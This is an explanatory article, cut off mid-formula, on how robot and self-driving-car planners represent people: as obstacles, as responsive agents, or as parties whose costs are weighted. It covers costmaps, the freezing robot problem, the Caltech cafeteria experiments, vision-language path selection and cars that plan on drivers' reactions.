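# When planning agents treat other people as obstacles in the environment

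## How a planner represents a person

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions by comparing their predicted benefits and drawbacks. Planners steer delivery robots and self-driving cars and move characters through video games. Language-model agents, which are large language models that act over many steps through tools, messages or game commands, also plan, though more loosely. Most of these systems work among people and have to represent them somehow. That representation strongly affects whether the system goes around a person, pushes past them or asks them to move.

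### Searching for the cheapest path

A standard planning problem has four parts: a starting state, such as a robot's position on a map; the actions available in each state and the states they lead to; a test for whether a state counts as the goal; and a cost for each action. The simplest cost is a step cost, a fixed amount added for each action or unit of time. If each move costs one, a plan of ten moves costs ten. A planner with a shortest-path objective looks only for the plan that reaches the goal at the lowest total step cost.

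The best-known method for finding such a plan is A* (pronounced "A-star"). *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) describes it for any problem that can be drawn as points joined by arrows, each with a cost. For every point n it has reached, A* adds g(n), the cost of the best route found so far from the start, to h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost. It always extends the point with the smallest total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), and stops when that point is a goal. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the goal, since no road is shorter. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns a path with the lowest possible cost.

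The proof assumes that every arrow has a cost of at least some fixed amount above zero, which keeps the search from running forever. This assumption is harmless on a road map, but among people it means that standing still to let somebody pass always adds to the plan's cost, because waiting is also an action.

The guarantee covers only the states, actions and costs that the designer supplied. If the designer assigned no cost to bruising a bystander's shin, the bruise doesn't affect which path has the lowest total cost.

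### The person as a blocked cell

Robots usually search a grid laid over the floor. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source collection of robot software, includes a package that builds such a grid, called a costmap. In the version that ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d* documents, sensor readings mark each cell as free, occupied or unknown. An occupied cell gets a "lethal" cost, meaning that a robot centred there would be hitting something. The package then spreads lower costs outwards from that cell, by default to a distance of 0.55 metres, so that the robot's whole body clears the obstacle. The grid is flat, so a table and a shoe at different heights over the same spot produce the same value.

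A person standing in a corridor enters the map the same way a pillar does, as occupied cells with a margin around them. When the person walks on, the sensor clears the old cells and marks new ones, and the planner searches again. The cells do not record that a person occupied them. The same is true of the current generation of the software, where Nav2's *Costmap 2D* lists three default layers: the fixed map, the obstacles that the sensors detect and the margin around them.

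*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in local planners, the lower-level planners that pick a robot's speed and turn from moment to moment. Two standard ones, the Dynamic Window Approach and Model Predictive Path Integral control, treat every range reading as a generic obstacle. Part of the difficulty is that most mobile robots with a flat laser scanner carry it 10 to 20 centimetres above the ground. At that height, a pedestrian shows up as two small clusters of points, one per leg, and software needs extra work to tell those from chair legs.

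*Socially Aware Planning for Indoor Navigation* (2025), a University of Tartu thesis, says that current navigation methods in general treat humans like any other obstacle. This is a fair description of a robot with no component for distinguishing people, but it is too broad as a general claim because researchers have been building planners with such components for many years.

When a planner adds something specific to people, it is usually a cost for passing near them. ROS Wiki's *Social Navigation Layers* describes an optional ROS package that takes in people's positions and raises the cost of the cells around each person, following a bell curve. The Tartu thesis does something similar for people detected by camera, using an asymmetric curve.

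How far this moves the robot depends on the step cost, and the distance can drop suddenly as the step cost rises. Suppose the curve has height A and width σ, each cell the robot crosses adds P to the cost of its path, and the robot can pass the person at a distance y to one side. On a grid with only straight moves, going out and coming back adds 2Py. If the robot starts from far away, the lower cell costs along the detour reduce the total by about Aσ√(2π) × (1 − exp(−y²/2σ²)). Stepping aside therefore lowers the total only when P is less than about 0.57A. Just below that threshold, the lowest-cost path passes about 1.6σ from the person. Just above it, the path runs straight through the middle of the curve, or right beside the person if their own cell is blocked. A designer who doubles the step cost to make the robot brisker may remove the margin altogether.

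Keeping away from a person does not show that a planner counts that person's interests. Sturtevant (2013), in *Incorporating Human Relationships Into Path Planning*, noted that video games mostly treat movement as a shortest-path problem, and proposed adding two penalties to the length of each step, one for being seen, or not seen, by another character and one for straying from a preferred distance. A character with a large gambling debt would then keep away from his bookie. Both penalties apply to the moving character, and the calculation leaves out the bookie's interests.

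### Three questions about any planner

What a planner makes of a person depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Can the person's behaviour depend on what the agent does?
2. Do costs to the person count in the objective?
3. Does the agent have social actions, and at what price?

In an obstacle model, the person moves the same way whatever the agent does, and their interests do not count. The simplest version represents the person as a blocked cell on the planner's map, while a more elaborate one uses a moving shape with a predicted path. In a responsive model, the person reacts to the agent, and their interests may or may not count. A party is a person whose interests count in the agent's choice and whom the agent can ask, inform or refuse.

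If a planner models a person as able to react, its plan changes even when nothing else does. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) compared several planners in a test where a robot and a person approached each other head-on. With a planner that did not anticipate any cooperation, the robot avoided the person by itself, with a sharp turn. With the paper's own planner, the robot turned early enough to show which side it would take, and both the robot and the person moved to avoid each other. With another planner, both gave way, but the robot's movement was hard to interpret and the person swayed back and forth before passing.

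Predicting people and giving weight to their interests are independent. If a robot correctly predicts that people jump aside when it drives at them fast, a shortest-path objective favors driving at them. A robot with a cruder model, which represents the person as a blocked cell, goes around. A more accurate prediction alone can therefore leave the person worse off. A planner can also give weight to a person's interests without predicting their behavior. The bell-curve costs in ROS penalize coming close to a person, but the map cannot represent how that person will react. A result about the accuracy of pedestrian prediction is therefore no evidence either way about whether the planner gives weight to the pedestrian's interests.

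Social actions are actions that work through another person, such as asking, telling, waiting, yielding or helping. A search can only return plans made of the actions it is given, and designers often leave social actions out. Sturtevant mentioned a "cry out" action that would make nearby characters turn and face the caller, but did not use it. A later robotics paper, *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (2017), did include social actions. Its planner makes a joint plan for the robot and the human, which the robot can use to suggest a course of action or ask for help. For movement, the paper treats the two paths as bands of different tightness, set so that the robot does most of the moving out of the way.

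A planner has reason to ask a person to move only if its model of that person allows for a response. If it models the person as staying in place whatever happens, a request adds steps and changes nothing, so a planner that penalises extra steps will never make one. Giving such a planner the ability to speak does not help by itself.

### A corridor, worked through

Suppose a robot has to reach the far end of a corridor, a person is standing in the way, and the robot has three plans. The figures are invented, and they measure how bad each plan is for the person in the same unit as the robot's steps. This is a substantial assumption, because someone has to decide how many steps a shove is equivalent to.

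| Plan | Steps for the robot | Cost to the person | Total with weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 6 | 5 | 6 + 5λ |
| Take a detour | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask and wait (the person agrees) | 8 | 1 | 8 + λ |

The weight on others, λ, multiplies a cost to another person before the planner adds it to the agent's own cost. At λ = 0 the person's costs don't count, and at λ = 1 they count as much as the agent's. The economist Francis Edgeworth used such a weight in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he imagined two people making a contract, each with some sympathy for the other. The first would maximise P + λΠ instead of P alone, where P is that person's own utility and Π is the other's. Edgeworth called λ a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Work on self-driving cars has a similar quantity in its courtesy term, and work on simple grid worlds has one in its caring coefficients.

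The robot pushes when λ is below 0.5, because the total for pushing, 6 + 5λ, is then less than the total for asking, 8 + λ. It asks when λ is between 0.5 and 2, and takes the detour when λ is above 2, because 8 + λ is then more than the detour's total of 10. At λ = 1 the totals are 11 for pushing, 10 for the detour and 9 for asking, so asking is also the best plan for the two of them together.

If the robot cannot ask, pushing beats the detour when 6 + 5λ is less than 10, so the robot pushes at any weight below 0.8 and takes the detour above it. A robot with a weight of 0.6 therefore pushes in one design and asks in the other, even though its objective gives the person the same weight in both. Someone who saw only the pushing could easily conclude that the objective gives the person no weight, when the robot only lacks the option of asking. Being able to ask doesn't always benefit the person,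 though. With a weight between 0.8 and 2, the robot that cannot ask takes a detour that imposes no cost on the person, while the robot that can ask imposes a cost of 1 to save itself two steps.

How long asking takes matters as much as whether the robot can ask. If asking and waiting took 9 steps instead of 8, the robot would ask only with a weight between 0.75 and 1. Beyond 9.2 steps, no weight makes asking the best plan, and the robot behaves as if it could not speak.

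All of this assumes that the person agrees. Suppose instead that they agree with probability q, and that a refusal takes the robot two steps to hear, adds nothing to the person's cost, and leaves the robot to take the detour. At λ = 1, the cost of asking is then 9 if the person agrees and 12 if they refuse, or 12 − 3q on average. This is lower than the detour's certain cost of 10 only when q is above two thirds. A robot with this weight therefore needs a model of the person to estimate q before it can decide whether to ask.

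### A weight and a constraint

Unlike a weight, a constraint rules out a plan no matter how much the plan would save. Costmaps already contain such constraints for places. Nav2, for example, has a filter that marks restricted zones as impassable, so the planner will not route a robot through one even if that would be shorter.

Suppose the person in the corridor refuses to move, and the way round is now 60 steps long. Pushing still totals 6 + 5λ, so the robot pushes at any weight λ below 10.8. Even a robot with a weight of 10, which counts the person's costs ten times as heavily as its own, pushes past the person after the refusal, while a robot that is forbidden to push takes the 60 steps. In the weighted sum, the refusal only removes asking from the list of plans. The total for pushing stays the same unless the designer has included a separate penalty for overriding a refusal.

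A large enough weight would have produced the detour here, but the weight needed depends on the corridor. It is 0.8 when the way round takes 10 steps and 10.8 when it takes 60. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes the more general point that a fixed penalty gives a satisfactory answer only if its coefficient is close to the right multiplier, roughly the smallest value at which the constraint holds. Coefficients rarely carry over from one problem to the next, whereas a limit such as "no contact" does not need adjusting when the building changes.

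The problem is harder still when the agent can choose how hard to push. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and is adjusted towards those that bring more reward), points out that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the violation, typically matches the constraint exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. A squared penalty is close to zero for a very slight touch, so a robot with a finite coefficient will brush against a person a little if doing so saves any time. Penalties with a sharp corner at zero can match the constraint at a finite coefficient, under further conditions.

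Constraints can also fail. If a person blocks the only route, a robot that may not push people has no plan left and stays where it is, even if the person has collapsed and the robot is carrying the defibrillator. This is related to what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A constraint also rules out only the actions it specifies. A robot that may not push people but puts zero weight on them will block a doorway for an hour if that shortens its plan by one step.

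Designers can combine the two. Anthropic, for example, has done something comparable in words for its Claude models. The constitution it published in January 2026 keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in, and relies elsewhere on explained principles and judgement. Anthropic says it keeps the list short because firm rules, though they make a model more predictable and easier to test, can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw, much as in the defibrillator case.

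## Mobile robots among pedestrians

In the late 1990s, a robot named RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn, and another, MINERVA, soon did the same at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington. Trautman's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), describes RHINO as one of the first major deployments of an autonomous robot among people who were not following a script. RHINO steered with the Dynamic Window Approach, one of the local planners described earlier. Both robots inspired much further research, but Trautman knew of no large experiment on how robots cope when a crowd becomes dense.

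### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a robot that treats people as obstacles tends to stop. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Above a certain level of crowding, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours, even though there is usually a way through.

An obvious possible cause is the robot's uncertainty about where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. A simple predictor assumes that people keep walking at the same velocity, apart from small random accelerations, and its error grows with every second. If the estimate of a walker's velocity could be off by 0.3 metres per second in any direction, then after five seconds the walker could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, which covers about 7 square metres. Three such circles have about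 as much area as a room of 20 square metres.

Some researchers therefore built better models of how individuals walk. Others capped the uncertainty, on the grounds that the robot would soon see the people again and replan. Trautman and Krause argued that neither approach solves the problem in general. In the thesis's version of the argument, the planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost:

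J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df_1 … df_n

Here f_1 to f_n are the paths of n pedestrians, z is everything the robot has observed so far, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. If the predictions are perfect, no averaging is needed and J is just c calculated for n known pedestrian paths. Adding a pedestrian can only reduce the free space, so the lowest achievable J never falls as n grows. In a small enough room, even the best path eventually involves a collision or a very long detour.

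Suppose four people walk abreast down a corridor, with 20 centimetres between them, towards a robot that is 40 centimetres wide. Even a planner that knows their paths to the millimetre finds no way through. If the two people in the middle each move 15 centimetres aside, the gap between them grows to 50 centimetres and the robot fits. People routinely do this for each other. Trautman points to video of pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder who spread out when somebody comes the other way, and calls this joint collision avoidance.

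In this argument, "perfect prediction" means knowing the paths people will take whatever the robot does, since f_R does not appear in the probability p. A predictor that also accurately predicted how people would respond to the robot would find the gap in the corridor. The argument therefore applies only to models that treat people as obstacles, however accurate those models are.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

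Trautman and Krause proposed a responsive model called interacting Gaussian processes. It has three parts.

The first is a separate Gaussian process for each person's path. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which narrows as observations come in. Trautman built his from terms for straight-line walking, gentle curves and sensor noise, and fitted them to recorded walks. If a person's destination is known, the planner can treat it as one more observation at the end of the path.

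In a cafeteria, people's destinations are usually unknown, so a later version of the method handles several possible goals. Trautman divided the cafeteria floor into a grid, measured how long people lingered in each cell, and grouped the results into hot spots, which were around the edge of the room, where the food was. He also estimated how often people went from one hot spot to another and how long they took. The model treats each person's future as a mixture of possible sequences of stops and gives more weight to the sequences that best explain the person's steps so far.

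The second part is the interaction potential, which makes near-collisions unlikely. For every pair of people and every moment, the model multiplies the probability of a set of paths by

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0.9 and 0.99 in Trautman's work, sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, about 0.40 at a distance of h and about 0.87 at 2h. Because the factors multiply over time, five moments at a distance of h reduce the probability of the whole set of paths to about a hundredth.

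The third part is to include the robot as one more member of the crowd, with its own path model and its own goal. The result is a joint distribution:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z) × p(f_1 | z) × … × p(f_n | z)

where ψ is the product of all the interaction factors and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To choose its next move, the robot looks for the most probable set of paths for everybody, including itself, and takes the first step of its own. It then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation. Finding the most probable set exactly is too hard, so the software draws many random paths for each person and for the robot, combines them into sets, and weights each set by ψ.

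This method has no explicit step cost or weight on others, but the negative logarithm of its distribution is a sum of costs for each person's departure from the path the model expected, the robot's departure from its own, and close passes. The planner therefore trades a pedestrian's detour against the robot's. For a simple Gaussian prediction, the cost of displacing somebody by a given distance is inversely proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation of a person's predicted path cuts that cost to a quarter. Somebody who has just walked into view would tend to count for less than somebody the cameras have followed for several seconds, and it is hard to see an ethical reason for that difference.

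In *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, a later presentation from the Honda Research Institute, Trautman and Patel interpreted the spread of a prediction as a person's flexibility. They called their model of flexibility "impoverished" and wanted better ways to understand how willing people are to compromise. The model also treats passing on the left or right as equally acceptable, while most people prefer one side.

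### Why not assume that everyone gives way?

A simpler way to unfreeze a robot is to predict that people will clear whatever path it takes. Formally, the planner would use p(f_1, …, f_n | z, f_R), the probability of the pedestrians' paths given the robot's. Trautman and Krause rejected this approach because it assumes that the robot can control the crowd, and would produce "an obnoxious robot" that is overaggressive and potentially dangerous. Trautman describes this model as giving the robot priority, the obstacle model as giving the people priority, and the joint model as treating them as equivalent.

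The objection is a good argument against assuming that everyone gives way, but a weaker one against conditional predictions in general, since a model of how people respond to a robot could also include people who don't notice it or refuse to move. The joint model mainly improves the objective. It gives a bad score to a path that forces three people to jump aside, because their own path models make that improbable. If a planner instead uses a conditional prediction and an objective that covers only the robot's path and collisions, it gets no penalty for making people jump aside. Planners for self-driving cars that count on other drivers' reactions have the same problem.

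The joint model still predicts that people will cooperate, and some don't. Trautman answers that observations eventually outweigh this prediction. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot as it approaches, evidence accumulates that they will not yield, and the most probable set of paths becomes one in which the robot goes around them.

### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman first tried the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building at ETH Zurich. In each of ten runs, the software received the start and goal of a real pedestrian and had to plan a path through the recorded crowd. The average path was about 370 pixels long for the cooperative planner, 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a noncooperative planner. However, people in a recording can't react to a robot. The real pedestrian had already opened a gap in the crowd, so the test only measured whether the software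 would anticipate it.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, with five to thirty people in the room. The diners were there for lunch, though signs at the doors warned them about filming and a robot. Overhead cameras tracked them, and the planner considered the five most likely to collide with the robot. The team reported 488 completed runs out of about 800 attempts over roughly three months.

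The robot originally carried a laptop and a camera on a pole, and it was nearly invisible to people in denser crowds. This mattered because a planner that relies on people making room works only if they notice the robot. The team added camera arms to give it roughly the bulk of a human torso, then a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

The noncooperative planner used the same multiple-goal predictions of where each person would walk, but assumed that nobody would react to the robot. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The study counted a run as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision, and it counted these emergency stops as collisions because the team could not allow real ones.

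| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share unsafe, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, single goal | 89 | 25 | 28.1% | about 42% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, multiple goals | 108 | 21 | 19.4% | about 32% |

The last column adjusts for differences in the crowds the planners faced. No planner had an unsafe run in the emptiest conditions, which made up 11 of the noncooperative planner's 126 runs but 32 of the single-goal planner's 89. The adjusted figures apply each cooperative planner's failure rate at each level of crowding to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. After this adjustment, the better cooperative planner was unsafe about half as often as the noncooperative one, compared with less than a third as often in the raw figures. The adjusted figures are rough because some of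 the groups contain only a few runs, but the advantage still looks substantial.

When every path through the crowd appeared blocked, the noncooperative planner tended to send the robot slowly along the walls of the test area, but the robot's movements were too imprecise to do this safely. Trying to avoid everyone was therefore a large part of what made the planner unsafe. The cooperative planners were more likely to send the robot into the crowd, where people made room for it.

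A fourth planner, based on the Dynamic Window Approach, could only drive straight ahead and adjust its speed. Every tenth of a second it chose the fastest speed, up to 0.3 metres per second, that kept the predicted risk of collision below a threshold. This planner was safe by design, but when the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped until the crowd thinned. The researchers observed that people find a stationary robot hard to interpret, since it could be waiting for them or switched off. They deliberately gave this planner very few actions, so its failure does not show that every reactive planner would freeze at the same density.

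Six people also drove the robot by remote control, for a total of 85 runs. They did better than the software at every density. Trautman and colleagues describe the multiple-goal planner as comparable to these human operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre, but it was comparable only in the time it took. In the two densest groups of runs, above about 0.8 people per square metre, all five of the planner's runs were unsafe. The human drivers also found such crowds extremely difficult, although by definition they never needed an emergency stop.

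The main caveat is that Trautman, the operator, walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, and his presence probably affected how people behaved. He tried to behave the same way with every planner and hoped that many runs would even out any bias, but this may not be enough. If diners made more room for a robot with a man walking behind it, the planners that drove into the crowd would have benefited more than the one that kept to the walls. Trautman also decided when to stop the robot, and he had designed the planners he was testing.

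The planner represents people who make room for the robot and people who fail to, but not someone who blocks it on purpose. One diner did this. He was inspecting the robot while its software started up, and it began turning on the spot to look for a clear direction. When he realised what it was doing, he moved around with it, always staying directly in front, which the researchers called the "robot dance".

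Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, argued that hand-designed interaction potentials based on distance capture only simple interactions, and developed a different model of the joint distribution of everyone's paths. *Frozone*, by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), predicts the zone in which the robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. When Trautman and Patel tested several planners on crowd data, the Dynamic Window Approach and one planner trained by deep reinforcement learning still froze. Another learned planner did not freeze but collided too often to be worth deploying.

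### Choosing the least disruptive path

People expect others to do more than make room for them. A robot that passes between a photographer and her subject spoils the picture even if it hits no one. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

Their system runs on a four-legged Spot robot. It predicts people's movements over the next 2.4 seconds and adds them to a costmap, which A* searches for paths. A* alone returns only the shortest path, so the system scatters intermediate points across the area ahead and makes A* go through them to produce a variety of detours. It keeps three to six sufficiently different candidates and draws them onto the camera image. The vision-language model describes each path in a sentence, chooses one and gives a reason. A separate controller handles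 the robot's speed and last-moment avoidance, and can give the robot more than half of the responsibility for getting out of the way when a pedestrian approaches.

The choices first came from GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model that was too slow to steer a moving robot. The researchers had it label images from SCAND, a dataset of robots driven among pedestrians. They used 4,851 labelled images to train a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B, and another 574 for validation. They instructed GPT-4o to choose the path that best followed "common social conventions that most people obey daily" and to check whether the path would interrupt anyone. The training labels therefore reflect how GPT-4o applied those conventions, without input from the pedestrians.

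Fang and colleagues tested the system in four staged settings:

- a person on a ladder wiping a glass wall, where the robot should keep well clear in case of a fall
- two people talking as they walk, with a third person walking alone
- one person photographing another, with a bystander on the phone
- a queue at a vending machine

The researchers ran three trials of each planner in each setting. The table gives the average results for the first two settings. The "zone" is a square with 1.8-metre sides around the ladder in the first setting, and the space between the two talkers in the second.

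| Planner | Ladder: seconds to goal | Ladder: seconds in zone | Talkers: seconds to goal | Talkers: seconds in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28.48 | 0 | 28.49 | 0 |
| GSON (a vision-language model identifies groups) | 30.42 | 8.28 | 38.25 | 1.35 |
| VLM-Social-Nav (a vision-language model scores the next move) | 32.21 | 0.71 | over 90 | 0 |
| AttnGraph-RL (reinforcement learning) | 29.11 | 5.65 | over 90 | 0 |
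| ViNT (general visual navigation) | 46.24 | 12.32 | 47.14 | 1.43 |
| G-MPC (predicts the motion of groups) | 54.55 | 8.41 | 68.13 | 2.63 |

The new system was the fastest in both settings and stayed out of the zone, while AttnGraph-RL hit the ladder. The new system also stayed out of the zones in the photography and queue settings, where G-MPC spent averages of 3.67 and 20.26 seconds in them. The differences are clear, but three trials per setting give little evidence about rare failures. The people also stood or walked where the researchers had told them to. The researchers defined the zones themselves and chose measures that reduced the need for surveys, so the results show that the robot followed certain conventions, but not how much anyone minded when it didn't.

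The system selects among routes that A* has already found, but it also gives some weight to pedestrians' interests. Its instructions refer to other people's activities, and it can choose a longer path for their sake, which a shortest-path objective would never do. But the system has no explicit number for how many seconds of delay it should accept to avoid spoiling a photograph. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, a survey by Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), classes the method as "proposal selection". In the survey's general formula for a planner's cost, social cost is a separate term with its own weight, much like λ, which a designer can read and adjust. To find the equivalent weight in the selector, somebody would have to lengthen the polite detour gradually and see when the model switches to the rude path, a test the study did not include.

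The selector's instructions also require it to choose one of the candidate paths, so if they all cut through the queue, it has to choose the least bad one. It cannot propose waiting for the photographer to finish or asking to get past. Fang and colleagues list a related failure, in which earlier processing removes the best path before the model receives it. Another is that the model receives only the current camera image, so it can miss the part of a queue outside the frame.

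Much of the robot's politeness comes from the menu of paths that the vision-language model chooses from. In a separate test on ten recorded scenes, 39% of the sampled paths cut through a group of people when the planner did not predict their movements, compared with 9% when it predicted 2.4 seconds ahead. Better forecasts of where people would be produced this improvement before the model made any choice. In the terms used earlier, the people around this robot have some weight in its choices, but they are not yet parties, because the robot cannot ask them anything.

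### Delivery robots on pavements

These problems now occur outside the laboratory, with delivery robots on public pavements. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking the pavement. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that an error had caused several robots to reroute at once as they left their station for the day. Coco apologised for the inconvenience.

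It is unclear from the explanation what the error was, but separate planners can produce this outcome without any of them malfunctioning. Each robot can follow a reasonable route and keep a proper distance from every pedestrian, and together they can still fill the pavement. A runner can usually step into the road for a moment, while someone in a wheelchair may have to turn back and find a dropped kerb. A planner that measures only its distance from people does not account for this difference, or for the fact that a stationary robot can block someone's way without being close to them.

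Six weeks later, on 14 October, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, for standing in front of a delivery robot. Avride made the robot, according to *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026), and it was operating for Uber Eats, according to *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (PhillyVoice, 2026). Marvin had been blocking robots for months because she believes they take work from human couriers. When the police told her to move, she refused, saying she was exercising her right to protest, and they charged her with disorderly conduct. She reportedly plans to contest the charge, and *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she intends to block robots again.

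None of the planners in this section can represent what Marvin was doing well. A costmap would show her as occupied cells. Interacting Gaussian processes would first predict that she would make room and then, when she stayed put, look for a way around her, much as with the diner in the cafeteria. A vision-language model might recognise a protest, but it would still have to pick a path. She objected to the robot being there at all, so a wider berth or a more polite route would not have resolved her objection. Wilkins asks who is responsible for making sure that privately owned robots have room on public pavements. In this case the police made room by asking her to move and then arresting her when she refused.

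## Self-driving cars and human drivers

A self-driving car that treats other drivers as obstacles has trouble in heavy traffic, much like a robot in a packed cafeteria. In her 2016 talk *Autonomous Cars that Coordinate with People*, the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan argued that the obstacle model makes cars "ultra-defensive" because it leaves out how people interpret the car and respond to it. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), also by Dragan, gives examples of cars that may never merge onto a highway or may get stuck at a four-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop and then take turns.

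*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the obstacle model with one in which human drivers respond to the car. The car planned to change what other drivers did, as well as trying to stay out of their way.

### Planning on the driver's reaction

The planner first needs a model of what a driver is trying to do. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis (Sadigh, 2017), describes building one with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. One person drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The researchers assumed that this person's reward was a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and distance from other cars. They also assumed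 that the probability of a driver choosing a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward, and looked for the weights that best explained the recorded driving.

The planner then uses the learned reward, R_H, to predict how a driver will react to any plan u_R that the car might follow:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current state of the road and u_H is the driver's sequence of steering and pedal inputs. The modelled driver takes the car's plan as fixed and does as well as possible around it, which game theorists call a best response. The car chooses the plan whose best response gives the highest value of its own reward, R_R:

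u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

It carries out the first step of that plan, observes the road again and repeats the calculation.

Trying every possible plan would take too long, so the software improves a plan gradually by following the slope of R_R, which has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H*/du_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's movement on its own reward. The second is the indirect effect through the driver, calculated by multiplying how much the driver's reaction changes with the plan by how much that reaction affects the car's reward. In an obstacle model, du_H*/du_R is zero, so the second term disappears. The responsive planner calculates du_H*/du_R from the learned reward function. If edging left makes the driver brake and open a gap, the slope points towards edging left, and the car can indirectly steer the driver.

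This resembles the assumption that Trautman and Krause rejected for robots in crowds, that people will clear whatever path the robot takes. Sadigh's modelled driver gives way less readily, because braking hard or leaving the lane lowers the driver's reward, so the driver does so only when the alternatives are worse. But the driver always adapts to what the car has already committed to. Sadigh also assumed that the driver correctly anticipates the car's next moves. She acknowledged that this would work badly against an adversary, but defended it as good enough for everyday driving over short periods.

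### Cutting in, blocking and backing up

When the self-driving car's only goal was to make progress, it merged in front of the human driver and relied on them to brake. It merged behind the driver when it modeled them as an obstacle, as a poster by Sadigh and colleagues illustrates.

In other simulations, the researchers rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the driver. When rewarded for getting the driver to change lanes, the car blocked two lanes so that the driver moved into the third. When rewarded for letting the driver go first at a junction, it backed up slightly, which made it safer for the driver to proceed and also worked as a signal. The researchers had specified the effect on the driver in each case, but the planner found the manoeuvre without being programmed to perform it.

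Sadigh and colleagues then tested whether real people would react as the model predicted. Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, drove in a top-down simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the researchers rewarded the automated car for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the experimental conditions, they added a reward term for the desired effect on the human driver, such as a penalty equal to the square of the human's speed.

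| Effect that the car's reward included | What the drivers did, compared with the control condition | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | Moved further in the intended direction | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Get the driver to cross first | Crossed first significantly more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

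The effects were clear, though weaker than for a simulated driver that matched the model perfectly. The small p-values come from many drives by only ten people, so they are better evidence of how consistently these ten reacted than of how drivers in general would react. Dragan also reports that, in a simulator study, the car earned significantly more reward with the responsive model than with the obstacle model. That reward was the car's own, and a driver who braked to let it in may have had a worse trip.

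A model learned from one driver will not fit all drivers. In an extension in Sadigh's thesis, the car therefore keeps probabilities for different types of driver, such as attentive and distracted, and is rewarded for actions that reduce its uncertainty. The car nudges towards the next lane or brakes slightly in front of another driver, then updates the probabilities based on that driver's reaction. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that this worked significantly better than passive observation.

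The extension addresses a real danger, because cutting in front of somebody looking at a phone is much riskier than cutting in front of somebody watching the road. But the test itself imposes on the other driver, and distracted drivers are the least able to cope with a car braking ahead of them. The objective still penalises collisions during the test, but not alarming the driver.

### The courtesy term

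Self-driving cars' objectives covered only their own safety, speed and comfort, which hardly mattered while the cars stayed out of everyone's way. Once a planner could count on other drivers to brake, it could merge in ways that inconvenienced them. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), including Dragan, observed that as planning improved, cars went from too conservative to too aggressive, cutting people off or inching forward at intersections to go first. The cars had the same selfish objective as before, but a better model of people gave them more ways to pursue it.

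Sun and colleagues kept the best-response model and changed the objective. The car now minimises

C_R = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

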